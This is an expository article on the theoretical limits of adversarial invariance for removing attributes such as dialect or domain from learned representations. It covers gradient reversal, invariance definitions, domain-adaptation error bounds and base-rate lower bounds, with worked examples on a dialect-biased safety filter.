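# Theoretical limits on removing unwanted information from representations by adversarial invariance

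## What it means to remove information from a representation

Adversarial invariance is a method of training a machine-learning model so that its internal representation of an input reveals nothing about a chosen attribute of that input. Two networks train against each other, one producing the representation and the other trying to recover the attribute from it. Engineers have used the method to keep gender out of hiring scores, and to make a classifier trained on one kind of image work on another. Theoretical work, much of it since 2019, has shown that the method has limits. If the attribute correlates with what the model should predict, removing it completely causes errors. Even when one classifier cannot recover the attribute from a representation, another may be able to.

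### A filter that should ignore dialect

A safety filter is a classifier that flags or blocks harmful text entering or leaving a language model. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark, compares 18 of them. The filters label user prompts and model responses, for example as "safe" or "unsafe". One family, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, was trained on 1.19 million prompts and responses with safety labels.

In a simple filter of this kind, an encoder turns the message X into a vector of numbers Z, the representation. A smaller network, the task classifier, takes Z as input and predicts the target Y, whether the message is harmful. Training adjusts both networks so that the predictions match labels from human annotators. It does nothing to keep other information about the message out of Z. If the spelling and grammar of African American English help to predict the annotators' labels, the encoder will include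 information about them in Z.

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, review a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues in which classifiers labelled tweets in African American English offensive up to twice as often as other tweets. Annotators who knew the likely dialect of a tweet were significantly less likely to call it offensive, so part of the bias comes from the labels. Dialect is the unwanted attribute, A, in this example. The builders cannot just delete it from the input, because it has no separate field and affects the wording of the whole message.

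### Training against an adversary

Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, built a filter along these lines. They added a third network, the adversary, to the encoder and the task classifier, and used it only to predict A from Z. Every training message then needs both a harm label and a dialect label. They knew of no dataset with both, so they took the dialect labels from an existing model, counting a tweet as African American English when that model put the probability at 80% or more.

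In its usual form, adversarial training repeats four steps:

1. The encoder turns a batch of messages into representations.
2. The task classifier predicts Y from these vectors, and the adversary predicts A from the same vectors. Each prediction yields a loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse.
3. The task classifier and the adversary each adjust their own weights to lower their own loss.
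4. The encoder adjusts its weights to lower the task loss and to raise the adversary's loss.

With f for the encoder, c for the task classifier, d for the adversary and L for a loss, the objective fits on one line:

min over f and c, max over d:  L(c(f(X)), Y) − λ · L(d(f(X)), A)

The penalty weight λ sets how much removal matters relative to accuracy. At λ = 0 the adversary has no influence on the encoder. As λ grows, training allows a larger loss on Y for a given reduction in what the adversary can recover. The goal of training is a saddle point, where no change to f and c alone lowers the expression and no change to d alone raises it.

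Step 4 is awkward in practice. Neural networks learn by backpropagation, which works backwards from a loss through the layers to compute how each weight should change to lower that loss, but the encoder has to lower one loss and raise another. Ganin and Lempitsky solved this in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) with a gradient reversal layer, which has no weights and sits between the encoder and the adversary. The layer leaves Z unchanged on the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −λ on the backward pass. The adversary receives the ordinary gradient and gets better at predicting A, while the encoder receives the reversed gradient and moves in the direction that makes A harder to predict. Code that uses the layer can add the two losses and run standard training. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026)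 does this with one output for the hiring score, one for gender, and λ as a setting to tune.

Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) developed the method at length in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, where A is the domain that a data point comes from. In their smallest experiment, the labelled data were 300 points in a plane, forming two interlocking crescents, one for each class. The unlabelled data had the same shape, rotated by 35 degrees. An ordinary network with 15 hidden units classified the labelled points accurately but got some of the rotated ones wrong. The same network trained with an adversary classified both sets perfectly.

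Xia and colleagues changed one detail by training the encoder to push the adversary's output towards 0.5, a coin toss, instead of maximising the adversary's loss. The change makes sense because an adversary that is confidently wrong about every message has a large loss, but anyone could recover the dialect by flipping its answers. They also found the balance between the two terms delicate, and settled on a weight of 0.05 for the task and 0.95 for the removal of dialect.

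### Three meanings of "removed"

When training succeeds, the adversary does no better than guessing. The literature contains three accounts of what the encoder has then achieved, and they are not equivalent.

Marginal invariance means that Z has the same distribution for every value of A:

P(Z | A = 0) = P(Z | A = 1)

If a representation Z contains no information about dialect, messages in both dialects produce the same distribution of vectors, so any classifier that uses only Z must flag the same share of messages in each dialect.

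Conditional invariance asks for the same equality among inputs that share the same Y:

P(Z | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Z | A = 1, Y = y), for each y

The task classifier cannot distinguish between dialects among harmful messages or among harmless ones. The filter may still flag more messages in one dialect if more of them are labeled "harmful".

Z guards A against a class of classifiers if no classifier in that class predicts A from Z with a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. Belrose and colleagues proved in *LEACE* (2023) that Z is guarded against linear classifiers exactly when its mean is the same in every group defined by A. The usual losses are convex, so replacing every point with the mean of its group cannot raise a linear classifier's expected loss. If the group means are equal, every point then gets the same prediction, so the classifier cannot do better than the best constant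 guess.

Four small cases separate the definitions.

| Representation | Marginal invariance | Conditional invariance | Linear guardedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z = Y, with harm more common in one dialect | No | Yes | No |
| Z = 1 when exactly one of Y and A is 1; Y and A are independent fair coins | Yes | No | Yes |
| Z is one of four equally likely points, one per quadrant; opposite quadrants share a value of A; Y is left or right | No | No | Yes |
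| Z is a constant | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the first case, Z contains only the harm label, but the label gives some information about the dialect. The second case comes from *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026). Z alone carries no information about A, but Z and Y together determine A exactly. The third adapts an example from *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022). Both groups have their mean at the centre, so linear guardedness holds, although the quadrant determines A completely. A straight line that cuts off a single cluster still labels three quarters of the points correctly, which the definition permits because accuracy is not a convex loss. The constant representation satisfies every definition but is useless because it carries no information.

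The first row is an instance of a general conflict. Let r₀ and r₁ be the shares of harmful messages in the two groups, and suppose that conditional invariance holds. Each group's distribution of Z is then a mixture of the same two ingredients in different proportions, and subtracting one mixture from the other gives:

P(Z | A = 1) − P(Z | A = 0) = (r₁ − r₀) · [P(Z | Y = 1) − P(Z | Y = 0)]

The first factor on the right is the base-rate gap, the difference between the groups in how often Y is positive. The second is what Z reveals about Y. Marginal invariance requires their product to be zero, so when there is a base-rate gap, both kinds of invariance can hold only if Z carries no information about the task. He and colleagues also proved a linear version of this result, in which group means cannot be equal both overall and within each value of Y if there is a linear task signal. The base-rate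 gap can be large. In the chest radiographs they studied, 88% of the images with a chest tube also showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the images without a tube.

A designer who faces such a gap has to choose which kind of invariance to require. Conditional invariance seems the natural choice for the message filter because it permits a perfect filter, but it depends on Y being correct. If annotators marked harmless messages in one dialect as harmful, a filter can satisfy conditional invariance with respect to those labels and still reproduce the annotators' mistake.

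### Measuring what remains

Exact invariance is rare, so theorems about partial removal need a measure of the difference between P and Q, the distributions of Z in the two groups.

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event:

TV(P, Q) = max over events E of |P(E) − Q(E)|

The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their average M, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(P‖M), which is the mean of log(P/M) under P:

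JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

With logarithms to base 2 it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap.

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing Z reduces uncertainty about A, where H stands for entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty:

I(Z; A) = H(A) − H(A | Z)

If 30% of messages are harmful in one dialect group and 10% in another of equal size, a perfect filter with Z = Y gives a total variation of 0.2 between the groups' distributions of Z. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is about 0.047 bits, which equals the mutual information between Z and the dialect A because the groups are the same size. The best possible guess at the dialect is right 60% of the time with Z and 50% without it. Leakage is how well A can be predicted from Z compared with guessing, and the perfect filter has a little because Y is itself correlated with A.

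An adversary estimates a restricted form of total variation that considers only the events its class of classifiers can pick out. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* that this measure is zero for every pair of distributions if the class contains only constant functions, and equals total variation if it contains all classifiers. An adversary's failure to recover an attribute is therefore evidence only about adversaries of that type, and researchers who train new classifiers on the finished representation have often recovered the attribute.

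The last tool is the data-processing inequality, according to which computation cannot add information. If a prediction Ŷ depends only on Z, then:

I(Ŷ; A) ≤ I(Z; A)

Cleaning the representation and leaving the task classifier alone is attractive because, once Z is marginally invariant, every classifier later built on Z alone gives predictions independent of A. Guardedness against a limited class of classifiers does not give this guarantee. In the third row of the table, a four-way linear classifier can identify the quadrant, and its output then reveals A, even though no linear classifier can predict A from Z with lower loss than a constant prediction. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that this cannot happen when the task has only two possible answers, but their proof requires a restriction on the classifiers.

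### One problem under several names

Researchers in several fields arrived at this problem separately and describe it in different terms. In domain adaptation, A is the domain of origin, such as film reviews or book reviews, and the aim is to learn "domain-invariant features". In fair representation learning, A is a protected attribute such as race or gender. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, use the field's term "demographic parity" for predictions that are independent of A, and "equalized odds" for predictions that are independent of A among people with the same Y. Marginal invariance of Z guarantees demographic parity, and conditional invariance guarantees equalized odds. In privacy work, A is a fact that an outsider might infer. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) examines that risk for vectors exported from language models. *On Characterizing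 the Trade-off in Invariant Representation Learning* (2021) groups all three lines of work together and observes that most of it is empirical. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, identify cases in which a distribution-shift problem and a safety problem reduce formally to each other, so methods for one can be used for the other.

Domain adaptation and concept erasure differ in the information available. In the standard form of domain adaptation, the new domain has no labels, so nobody can check conditional invariance there directly. Concept erasure is often done without a particular Y in mind. It transforms a finished representation to remove A while keeping as much else as possible. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) defines the ideal Z as independent of A and at least as informative about X as any other deterministic representation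 independent of A.

Steering is closely related to erasure. It changes a model's internal activations while the model runs, in order to change its behaviour. The usual technique adds a vector to the activations and leaves the model's weights unchanged (*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, 2026). A common way to compute that vector is to run many pairs of contrasting prompts through the model and average the differences between their activations (*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, 2026). For an attribute with two values, steering can therefore move activations along the difference between the group means, which is also the direction that linear erasure with LEACE maps to zero.

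### Whether it is gone, and what that costs

Removing information from a representation should be judged by both how much attribute information remains and how much task information is lost. *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (Zhao, Dan and colleagues, 2020) plots each representation Z as a point with two coordinates, I(Y; Z) for the information it keeps about the target and I(A; Z) for the information it keeps about the attribute. A constant representation is at the origin. The ideal representation keeps everything about Y and nothing about A, but a dependence between Y and A can make this impossible. By the data-processing inequality, if Z determines Y, then Z must carry at least as much information about A as Y does. In the example with 30% and 10%, that minimum is 0.047 bits, and no choice of encoder or λ can get below it without losing some information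 about Y. Requiring full marginal invariance instead leads to prediction errors, which Zhao and Gordon bound from below by the base-rate gap.

To test whether A is gone, researchers train classifiers called probes on the finished, fixed representation, but the result holds only for the kinds of probe they have tried. They measure what removal sacrifices as a loss of accuracy on Y, preferably for each group separately and at several strengths of removal. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) reports that nonlinear classifiers could still recover the attribute after earlier erasure methods, and that nobody had tracked how this loss grows as erasure proceeds. Training can also reduce accuracy on Y without removing much of A. In the dialect filter of Xia and colleagues, the adversary's accuracy had fallen by only about 2 to 10 percentage points when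 further training made the filter's own accuracy drop sharply.

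## Why matching two domains does not guarantee accuracy in both

In domain adaptation, engineers remove the domain of origin from the representation Z because they expect this to improve accuracy on a new domain. But giving Z the same distribution in both domains does not guarantee that a classifier accurate on the source domain will be accurate on the new one. That guarantee requires labels from the new domain or an assumption that stands in for them. Suppose a company has email that its current users have marked as spam or not spam, which is the source domain, and wants its filter to work on the email of a user who has marked nothing, which is the new domain. (Most papers call the new domain the "target domain", a different use of the word from the target Y.) Even if Z has the same distribution in both sets of email, the filter may be accurate for the current users and inaccurate for the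 new one.

### The bound behind the method

Many of these methods rest on a theorem that Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) proved in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Let ε_S(h) and ε_N(h) be the error rates of a classifier h in the source and the new domain. For every h in a class of classifiers ℋ:

ε_N(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, N) + J

The first term is the source error, which the company can measure because it has source labels. The second is a distance between the domains. J is the lowest joint error, ε_S + ε_N, that any single classifier in ℋ can reach. (The papers write it as λ, but it is unrelated to the penalty weight in adversarial training.) When the distance is estimated from finite samples, the bound has one more term, which shrinks as the samples grow.

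The distance is a version of the H-divergence, which is twice the total variation restricted to events that some classifier in ℋ can pick out. Ben-David and colleagues preferred it to total variation because no method can estimate total variation accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. To estimate an H-divergence, they train a classifier to tell the two domains apart, and take the best one in the class:

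½ d = 1 − (its error rate on source points + its error rate on new points)

If the best domain classifier is wrong about 20% of the points from each domain, half the divergence is 0.6. If it can only guess, the two error rates sum to 1 and the divergence is zero. Telling the domains apart is the adversary's task in adversarial training, and it requires no labels for Y. The divergence in the bound itself is computed over the sets of inputs on which two classifiers in ℋ disagree.

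To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier whose joint error is J. In the new domain, the error rate of h is at most the error rate of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree. By the definition of the distance, this disagreement rate differs between the new domain and the source by at most ½ d(S, N). In the source, h and h* disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). The error rate of h in the new domain is therefore at most ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, N) plus the error rates of h* in the two domains, which sum to J.

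The bound is an upper limit on the error in the new domain. If its three terms are all small, the error must also be small, but a large term does not mean that the error is large.

### The term that nobody measures

Adversarial training lowers the first two terms, with the distance measured between the two distributions of Z. The training objective omits J because J depends on errors in the new domain, which has no labels. People usually assume that J is small, which is reasonable for raw email because users broadly agree on what spam is. When the classifier receives Z instead of X, J becomes the lowest joint error of any classifier that uses only Z, so it can change as the encoder changes Z during training.

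Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019) proved in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* that passing from X to Z cannot increase the distance or decrease J. Bouvier, Very and colleagues (2020) point out in *Robust Domain Adaptation* that this is because the distance is a maximum over pairs of classifiers, while J is a minimum over classifiers. A poorer representation supports fewer classifiers, so the maximum cannot rise and the minimum cannot fall.

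The name of this result, "Invariance hurts adaptability", is slightly stronger than what it proves. Both inequalities allow equality, and an encoder that discards only irrelevant background leaves J unchanged. But an engineer who sees the source error and the distance fall cannot tell whether J has risen by more.

Low joint error does not require invariance either. In one experiment on Office31, a standard set of office-object photographs, Bouvier and colleagues trained a representation to minimise the joint error directly, using labels from both domains. The classes formed well-separated clusters, but within each cluster the points from the two domains stayed apart, so the domain could still be predicted from Z.

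### A perfect match that ruins every classifier

Zhao and colleagues constructed a one-dimensional example in which the joint error J rises from 0 to 1. Random guessing in both domains also gives a joint error of 1, and J cannot exceed 1 if ℋ allows a classifier's answers to be flipped.

- In the source domain, x is uniform on (−1, 0), and Y = 1 when x > −½.
- In the new domain, x is uniform on (1, 2), and Y = 1 when x < 3/2.

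A classifier that outputs 1 exactly when x lies between −½ and 3/2 makes no mistakes in either domain. An encoder that adds 1 to every source point and subtracts 1 from every new point makes Z uniform on (0, 1) in both domains, which is exact marginal invariance. But a source point now has Y = 1 when z > ½, and a new point has Y = 1 when z < ½. For example, z = 0.8 comes either from x = −0.2, where Y is 1, or from x = 1.8, where Y is 0. At every z the correct answers in the two domains are opposite, so any classifier is wrong in exactly one of them. Its joint error is therefore 1, and any reduction in the source error raises the error in the new domain by the same amount.

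The example shows only that invariance can fail. Another encoder also aligns the same two domains perfectly. It folds the line at x = ½, sending source points to x + 1 as before, but new points to 2 − x. Both domains then have Y = 1 when z > ½.

| Encoder | ½ d(S, N) | J | New-domain error of a classifier that is perfect on the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (interval classifiers on x) | 1 | 0 | Between 0 and ½ |
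| Slide the new domain onto the source | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fold the line at ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The adversarial objective has the same value for sliding and folding because the source points are in the same places with the same labels, and the unlabelled points have the same distribution. Only the architecture and the starting weights can bias training toward one encoder or the other. Half of the points in each domain have Y = 1, so the failure does not come from the base-rate gap that a lower bound in the same paper depends on.

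Tanwani (2020), in *DIRL*, trained an object recogniser on simulated images for a robot that tidies floors, and warned that a representation could align the simulated and real distributions perfectly while matching simulated apples with real oranges. *DIRL* therefore used a small number of labelled real images and aligned each class separately. Accuracy on real objects rose from 26.8% to 91.0%, but the method also added a loss that pushes the classes apart, so the gain cannot be attributed to the labels alone.

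### Putting the disagreement into the bound

In the sliding example J jumps because the two domains come to disagree about what each z means. Zhao and colleagues therefore proved an upper bound with that disagreement in place of J. Let f_S(x) and f_N(x) be the probabilities that Y = 1 given the input x in each domain. Then:

ε_N(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + d̃(S, N) + min{ E_S|f_S − f_N|, E_N|f_S − f_N| }

Here d̃ is the largest difference between the two domains in the probability of an event of the form "h and h′ differ by more than t", for h and h′ in ℋ. The third term is the average disagreement between the two labelling functions, over source points or over new points, whichever is smaller. The proof starts with the error of h in the new domain, measured against f_N. Moving to the source points adds at most d̃, and replacing f_N with f_S there adds at most their average disagreement on those points.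 Taking the two steps in the opposite order gives the same bound with the disagreement averaged over new points. The change of domain treats a labelling function as a member of ℋ, so ℋ has to contain f_S and f_N.

Ben-David and colleagues had already proved a bound with the same third term, but their second term was the full variation distance. The newer version replaces that with a distance that an adversary can estimate. Applied to Z, the third term correctly distinguishes the two encoders, since it is 1 for the sliding encoder and 0 for the folding one. It is less reliable on the raw inputs, because it depends on how one defines a labelling function at points that its own domain never produces. If one extends the source rule "Y = 1 when x > −½" to the new domain, the two labelling functions disagree half the time, even though a single classifier is perfect in both domains.

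It also needs labels from the new domain, as J does. The usual way to avoid them is to assume that P(Y | X) is the same in both domains, an assumption called covariate shift. The third term is then zero on the inputs, but the classifier works on Z, and Johansson and colleagues showed that the assumption can hold for X and fail for Z. P(Y | Z = z) is an average of P(Y | x) over all the inputs x that the encoder maps to z, weighted by how common each x is in the domain. If the encoder merges inputs with different labels, and the domains contain them in different proportions, the averages differ. Only an invertible encoder rules this out for arbitrary domains.

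Bouvier and colleagues split the error differently, into an invariance term for the distributions of Z, a transferability term for any shift in the relationship between Z and Y, and the error of the best predictor from Z in the new domain. The first two terms are both zero exactly when the pair (Z, Y) has the same distribution in both domains. That is impossible if the domains have different base rates, so the bound is never tight in the most common real cases. To address this, they give source points unequal weights. If the weights equal the ratio of the two densities of Z, both terms can be zero despite different base rates, as long as the expected Y at each z is the same in both domains. Again, only labels from the new domain could confirm that condition, and their training procedure uses the classifier's own predictions in place of those labels.

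### Overlap, and what an encoder throws away

Accuracy often doesn't require matching the distributions. Suppose the new user receives the same kinds of email as everyone else, but in different proportions. The source then has examples of every kind of email the filter will receive, so a filter trained on the source alone can be accurate, given enough data. Accuracy in such a case depends on whether the source's support, the set of inputs that can occur in it, covers the new domain. Johansson and colleagues illustrate the difference between covering a domain and matching its distribution with two pairs of densities. The source covers the new domain completely in the first pair and only partly in the second, yet the second pair is closer under maximum mean discrepancy, a common distance for matching distributions.

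Their own bound on the error in the new domain has three parts:

1. The source error, with points reweighted to resemble the new domain wherever the source has enough data.
2. A penalty for the extra probability that the new domain has in regions where source data are scarce. In the two pairs of densities, this support gap is 0 and 0.33.
3. The information loss, which is the extra error in the new domain because the encoder merged inputs that needed different answers there.

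The first two terms can be estimated without new labels, but the third cannot. The third term is zero for every invertible encoder, but an invertible encoder cannot increase the overlap between the domains, which is the reason for using the method. An encoder that brings separate domains together has to merge inputs, and there is no way to check whether it merges the right ones without new labels.

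In a second example, each input has two features between −1 and 1, and Y is 1 when the second feature is positive. The features always have opposite signs in the source domain and the same sign in the new domain. The encoder can keep only one feature. Each feature alone is uniformly distributed in both domains, so keeping either one gives perfect invariance, and either one predicts Y perfectly in the source. If the encoder keeps the second feature, the classifier is right in both domains. If it keeps the first, the classifier learns to answer 1 when that feature is negative, and it is wrong about every point in the new domain. The objective does not favor the second feature over the first, even though keeping the second gives an invariant representation that predicts Y perfectly in both domains.

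Forcing the two domains to have equal distributions in the representation can reduce accuracy even when overlap is complete. Johansson and colleagues tested this with handwritten digits, keeping all ten in the source domain and removing some from the new domain, which changed the class proportions. As they removed more digits, the accuracy of adversarial training in the new domain fell steadily. They then froze the representation Z and fitted a new classifier to it with labels from the new domain. This classifier was almost as accurate as a network trained entirely on those labels. Z had therefore kept most of the information about the digits, and the errors arose because the source classifier did not fit the new domain's digits as Z represented them.

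### Why a cleverer algorithm does not help

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows that no learner, adversarial or otherwise, can rule out these failures when it has only labelled source data and unlabelled new data. There are three assumptions involved: the domains are close in the distance that appears in the bound, some classifier in ℋ has a low joint error, and P(Y | X) is the same in both domains. The bound shows that the first two together are enough, but the theorems show that the third cannot replace either of them.

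One construction places evenly spaced points along a line. The source domain contains the odd-numbered points, all with Y = 0, and the new domain contains the even-numbered points, all with Y = 1. ℋ contains the classifiers that output 1 below some threshold and 0 above it. Two such classifiers disagree on an interval, and every interval contains almost the same share of odd points as of even ones, so the distance between the domains approaches zero as the spacing shrinks. P(Y | X) is trivially the same in both domains because no point occurs in both, yet the lowest joint error is close to 1.

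To extend this to all algorithms, consider two possible worlds. Every even point has Y = 1 in one world and Y = 0 in the other. The learner receives the same data in both, because it sees labels only for odd points. Whatever classifier it produces, its errors in the two worlds sum to 1, so at least one of them is ½ or more. Therefore, for every algorithm, there is a labelling under which the error is at least ½ with probability at least ½, no matter how much more data of the same kind the learner collects.

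This worst-case result shows that no guarantee is possible under the stated assumptions, but it does not show how often the bad labelling occurs in practice. An adversarial learner can make the first assumption hold in the space of Z, but whether the second holds there depends on labels the learner does not have.

The same paper shows that reweighting, a remedy that Bouvier and colleagues later combined with invariance, can increase error in the new domain. Let the source be uniform between 0 and 1, with Y = 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and Y = 1 elsewhere, and let the new domain lie between 0.9 and 1. The classifier answers 1 below a threshold and 0 above it. Ordinary training sets the threshold at 0.7, so the classifier answers 0 throughout the new domain. Reweighting the source to resemble the new domain moves the threshold to 1, so the classifier answers 1 there instead. This cuts the error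 from 100% to zero if the new points have Y = 1 but raises it from zero to 100% if they have Y = 0, and the training data are identical in both cases.

Stronger assumptions help only to a limited extent. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, assumed that the domains are very closely related and that a small class contains a perfect classifier for the new domain. Even then, the amount of data required grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some settings, most of that data can be unlabelled examples from the new domain, which are easy to obtain. This proves that unlabelled data can be useful, which supports methods that try to exploit it.

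### Domains that supply no data in advance

A filter may also have to work in domains from which its builders have no data, labelled or not. This problem is called domain generalisation. The builders train the filter on several other domains and hope that what these domains share will carry over. Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, asked which properties of a representation are sufficient for this and which are necessary. In their model, each input arises from a causal factor, which determines Y, and an environmental feature, which only correlates with Y. They assume unlimited data from each training domain, that causal factors with different implications for Y never produce the same input, and that the training domains together cover every value of the causal factor.

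Under these assumptions, a classifier that is optimal in every training domain is also optimal in every unseen one if its representation depends on the causal factor alone. Such a representation is invariant in the sense that it gives the same vector to all inputs with the same cause. It may not be marginally invariant, though, because some causes may be more common in one domain than in another. The distribution of Z can then differ between domains, and an adversary could still recover some information about the domain from Z.

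Some classifier on the representation Z can be optimal in all domains if and only if Z retains all the information that X contains about the invariant features. Z may also retain any amount of other information. Forcing the distributions of Z to match across domains can violate this condition, or can make the classifier worse on the training domains when their base rates differ.

The benchmark results fit this account, though the differences are small. Over five image datasets, ordinary training without an invariance penalty averaged 63.3% accuracy on unseen domains, and domain-adversarial training averaged 62.6%. Vuong and colleagues reached 64.6% by aligning only inputs for which the classifier makes the same prediction. In a separate test, they penalised the total information in Z about the input and raised the weight of that penalty from 1 to 100. Accuracy fell from 82.6% to 44.1% when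 sketches were the unseen domain, but only from 97.7% to 97.5% when photographs were, so testing on photographs alone would have made the discarded information seem useless.

Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, do without causal assumptions. They assume only that some classifier in ℋ has a tolerable error in every domain of a family, the many-domain counterpart of a small J. In their illustration, this classifier is wrong up to 30% of the time, while a classifier that exploits the peculiarities of one domain is wrong 1% of the time there. The learner sees a random sample of domains and chooses the classifier whose worst error among them is lowest, without any step that makes Z invariant.

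The number of domains the learner needs to observe depends on what Dwork and colleagues call the domain shattering dimension. This is the size of the largest set of domains for which ℋ contains, for every subset, a classifier that does well on that subset and badly on the rest. It is at most of the order of v · log(1/α), where v is the VC dimension, a measure of how rich ℋ is, and α is the margin between the learner's allowed error and the best classifier's error. If all the domains are close in a modified H-divergence, the dimension is 1. Dwork and colleagues report a narrower guarantee for an earlier method that learned representations adversarially under the same assumptions. That guarantee extends to unseen domains only when every possible domain is close in H-divergence to an observed one.

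## The error that invariance forces when base rates differ

If two groups or domains differ in how often Y is positive, a marginally invariant representation Z must cause errors in at least one of them. In the sliding example, the groups had equal base rates, so a better encoder could match the two domains without adding errors. When base rates differ, no encoder can do this, regardless of the penalty weight or the amount of data. For example, a filter that uses only Z flags the same share of messages in each dialect, so if the true shares of harmful messages differ, it flags the wrong share in at least one dialect.

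### From the base-rate gap to the error

Zhao and Gordon turned this observation into a bound. Let r₀ and r₁ be the shares of harmful messages in the two groups, ε₀ and ε₁ the error rates of any classifier that works on Z, and Z₀ and Z₁ the representation in each group. Then:

ε₀ + ε₁ ≥ |r₁ − r₀| − TV(Z₀, Z₁)

The left side is the joint error, and the right side is the base-rate gap minus the total variation distance between the groups' representations. To prove the inequality, let p₀ and p₁ be the shares of messages that the filter flags in the two groups.

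1. Within a group, |r₀ − p₀| ≤ ε₀ and |r₁ − p₁| ≤ ε₁. If 30 messages in 100 are harmful and the filter flags 18, it has missed at least 12. It may have made more mistakes than that, because a miss and a false alarm cancel out in the count.
2. Between the groups, |p₁ − p₀| ≤ TV(Z₀, Z₁). The filter flags a message when Z falls in a certain set of vectors, which is one of the events over which total variation takes its maximum. A filter that tosses coins obeys the same inequality, by the data-processing inequality.
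3. By the triangle inequality, |r₁ − r₀| ≤ |r₁ − p₁| + |p₁ − p₀| + |p₀ − r₀|. Steps 1 and 2 limit the three terms on the right to ε₁, TV(Z₀, Z₁) and ε₀.

Subtracting the total variation from both sides gives the bound. Without step 2, the same argument gives a version that depends only on the filter's decisions:

ε₀ + ε₁ ≥ |r₁ − r₀| − |p₁ − p₀|

This version is at least as strong, and it applies to any method that equalizes the flagged shares, even one that doesn't change Z. Neither version depends on how the encoder computed Z. Some engineers give each domain its own encoder, but Zhao and colleagues point out that this does not help.

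### A filter for two dialects

Suppose 10% of messages are harmful in the first dialect and 30% in the second, and a perfect filter exists. A filter that satisfies marginal invariance must flag the same share of messages in both dialects, so its joint error is at least 0.20. The table gives the lowest possible error rates for several values of that share.

| Share flagged in both dialects | Error in the first dialect | Error in the second dialect | Joint error |
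|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 20% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 30% | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |

Flagging any share from 10% to 30% reaches the minimum, but the kind of mistake differs. At 10%, the filter misses two thirds of the harmful messages in the second dialect. At 30%, it catches everything harmful but also flags 20 harmless messages in every 100 from the first dialect. The theorem gives no reason to prefer either, but it does imply that the higher of the two groups' error rates is at least half the gap in base rates, which is 0.10 here.

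A representation with only three values can reach 0.20. In each dialect, the encoder gives the value a to 10% of messages, b to 20% and c to 70%. All messages with value a are harmful and all those with value c are harmless. Messages with value b are harmless in the first dialect and harmful in the second. Each value is equally common in both dialects, so Z is marginally invariant. A classifier can label a and c correctly, but either answer for b is wrong in exactly one dialect, as at every point in the sliding example.

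The encoder has to detect each message's dialect to assign these values, because it treats harmful messages differently in the two dialects. It therefore uses A to produce a Z that contains no information about A.

### The Jensen–Shannon version

Zhao and colleagues had proved an earlier bound of the same kind for domain adaptation, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Write JS(Y) for the divergence between the two domains' distributions of Y, and JS(Z) for the divergence between their distributions of Z. If JS(Z) is no larger than JS(Y), then:

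ε₀ + ε₁ ≥ ½ (√JS(Y) − √JS(Z))²

The proof follows the same path. The divergence itself does not obey the triangle inequality, but its square root does, so √JS(Y) is at most √JS(Z) plus the distance between true and predicted labels in each domain. A lemma of Lin's limits the Jensen–Shannon divergence to the total variation, which makes those two distances at most √ε₀ and √ε₁. This gives:

√ε₀ + √ε₁ ≥ √JS(Y) − √JS(Z)

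Squaring both sides, and using the fact that (√ε₀ + √ε₁)² is never more than 2(ε₀ + ε₁), completes the proof.

With base rates of 30% and 10%, JS(Y) is about 0.047 in base-2 logarithms. Exact invariance makes JS(Z) zero, so the bound is about 0.023, less than an eighth of the 0.20 that the total variation bound gives for the same filter. Most of the loss comes from using Lin's lemma to replace the Jensen–Shannon divergence with the total variation, because for small differences the divergence shrinks roughly with the square of the total variation. The last step can lose another factor of two when all the errors fall in one domain. Zhao and Gordon prove the Jensen–Shannon bound again, along with their own total variation bound and a third based on the Hellinger distance, which would be about 0.017 here. They note that the total variation bound is the largest of the three under exact invariance.

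When Z is only partly invariant, the Jensen–Shannon bound can be larger than the total variation bound. Suppose that Z has two values, and that the second value has probability 0.4 in the first dialect and 0.6 in the second. The total variation is 0.2, equal to the base-rate gap, so the total variation bound is zero. JS(Z) is only about 0.029, so the Jensen–Shannon bound is about 0.001, which is tiny but enough to prove that no filter can be perfect on this Z.

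In domain adaptation, the errors fall mostly on the new domain because training reduces the source error. If the source error is zero and the representations have exactly the same distribution in both domains, the error in the new domain is at least the base-rate gap. An engineer without labels from the new domain does not know how large that gap is.

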